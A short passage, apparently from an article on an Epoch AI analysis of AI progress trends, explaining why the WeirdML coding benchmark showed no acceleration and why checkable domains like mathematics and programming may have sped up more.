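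On the fourth measure, based on the coding benchmark WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. WeirdML gives models only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions. But the WeirdML data covers only about a year before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a break. The three measures that sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Progress on tasks without such checks may not have sped up as much.
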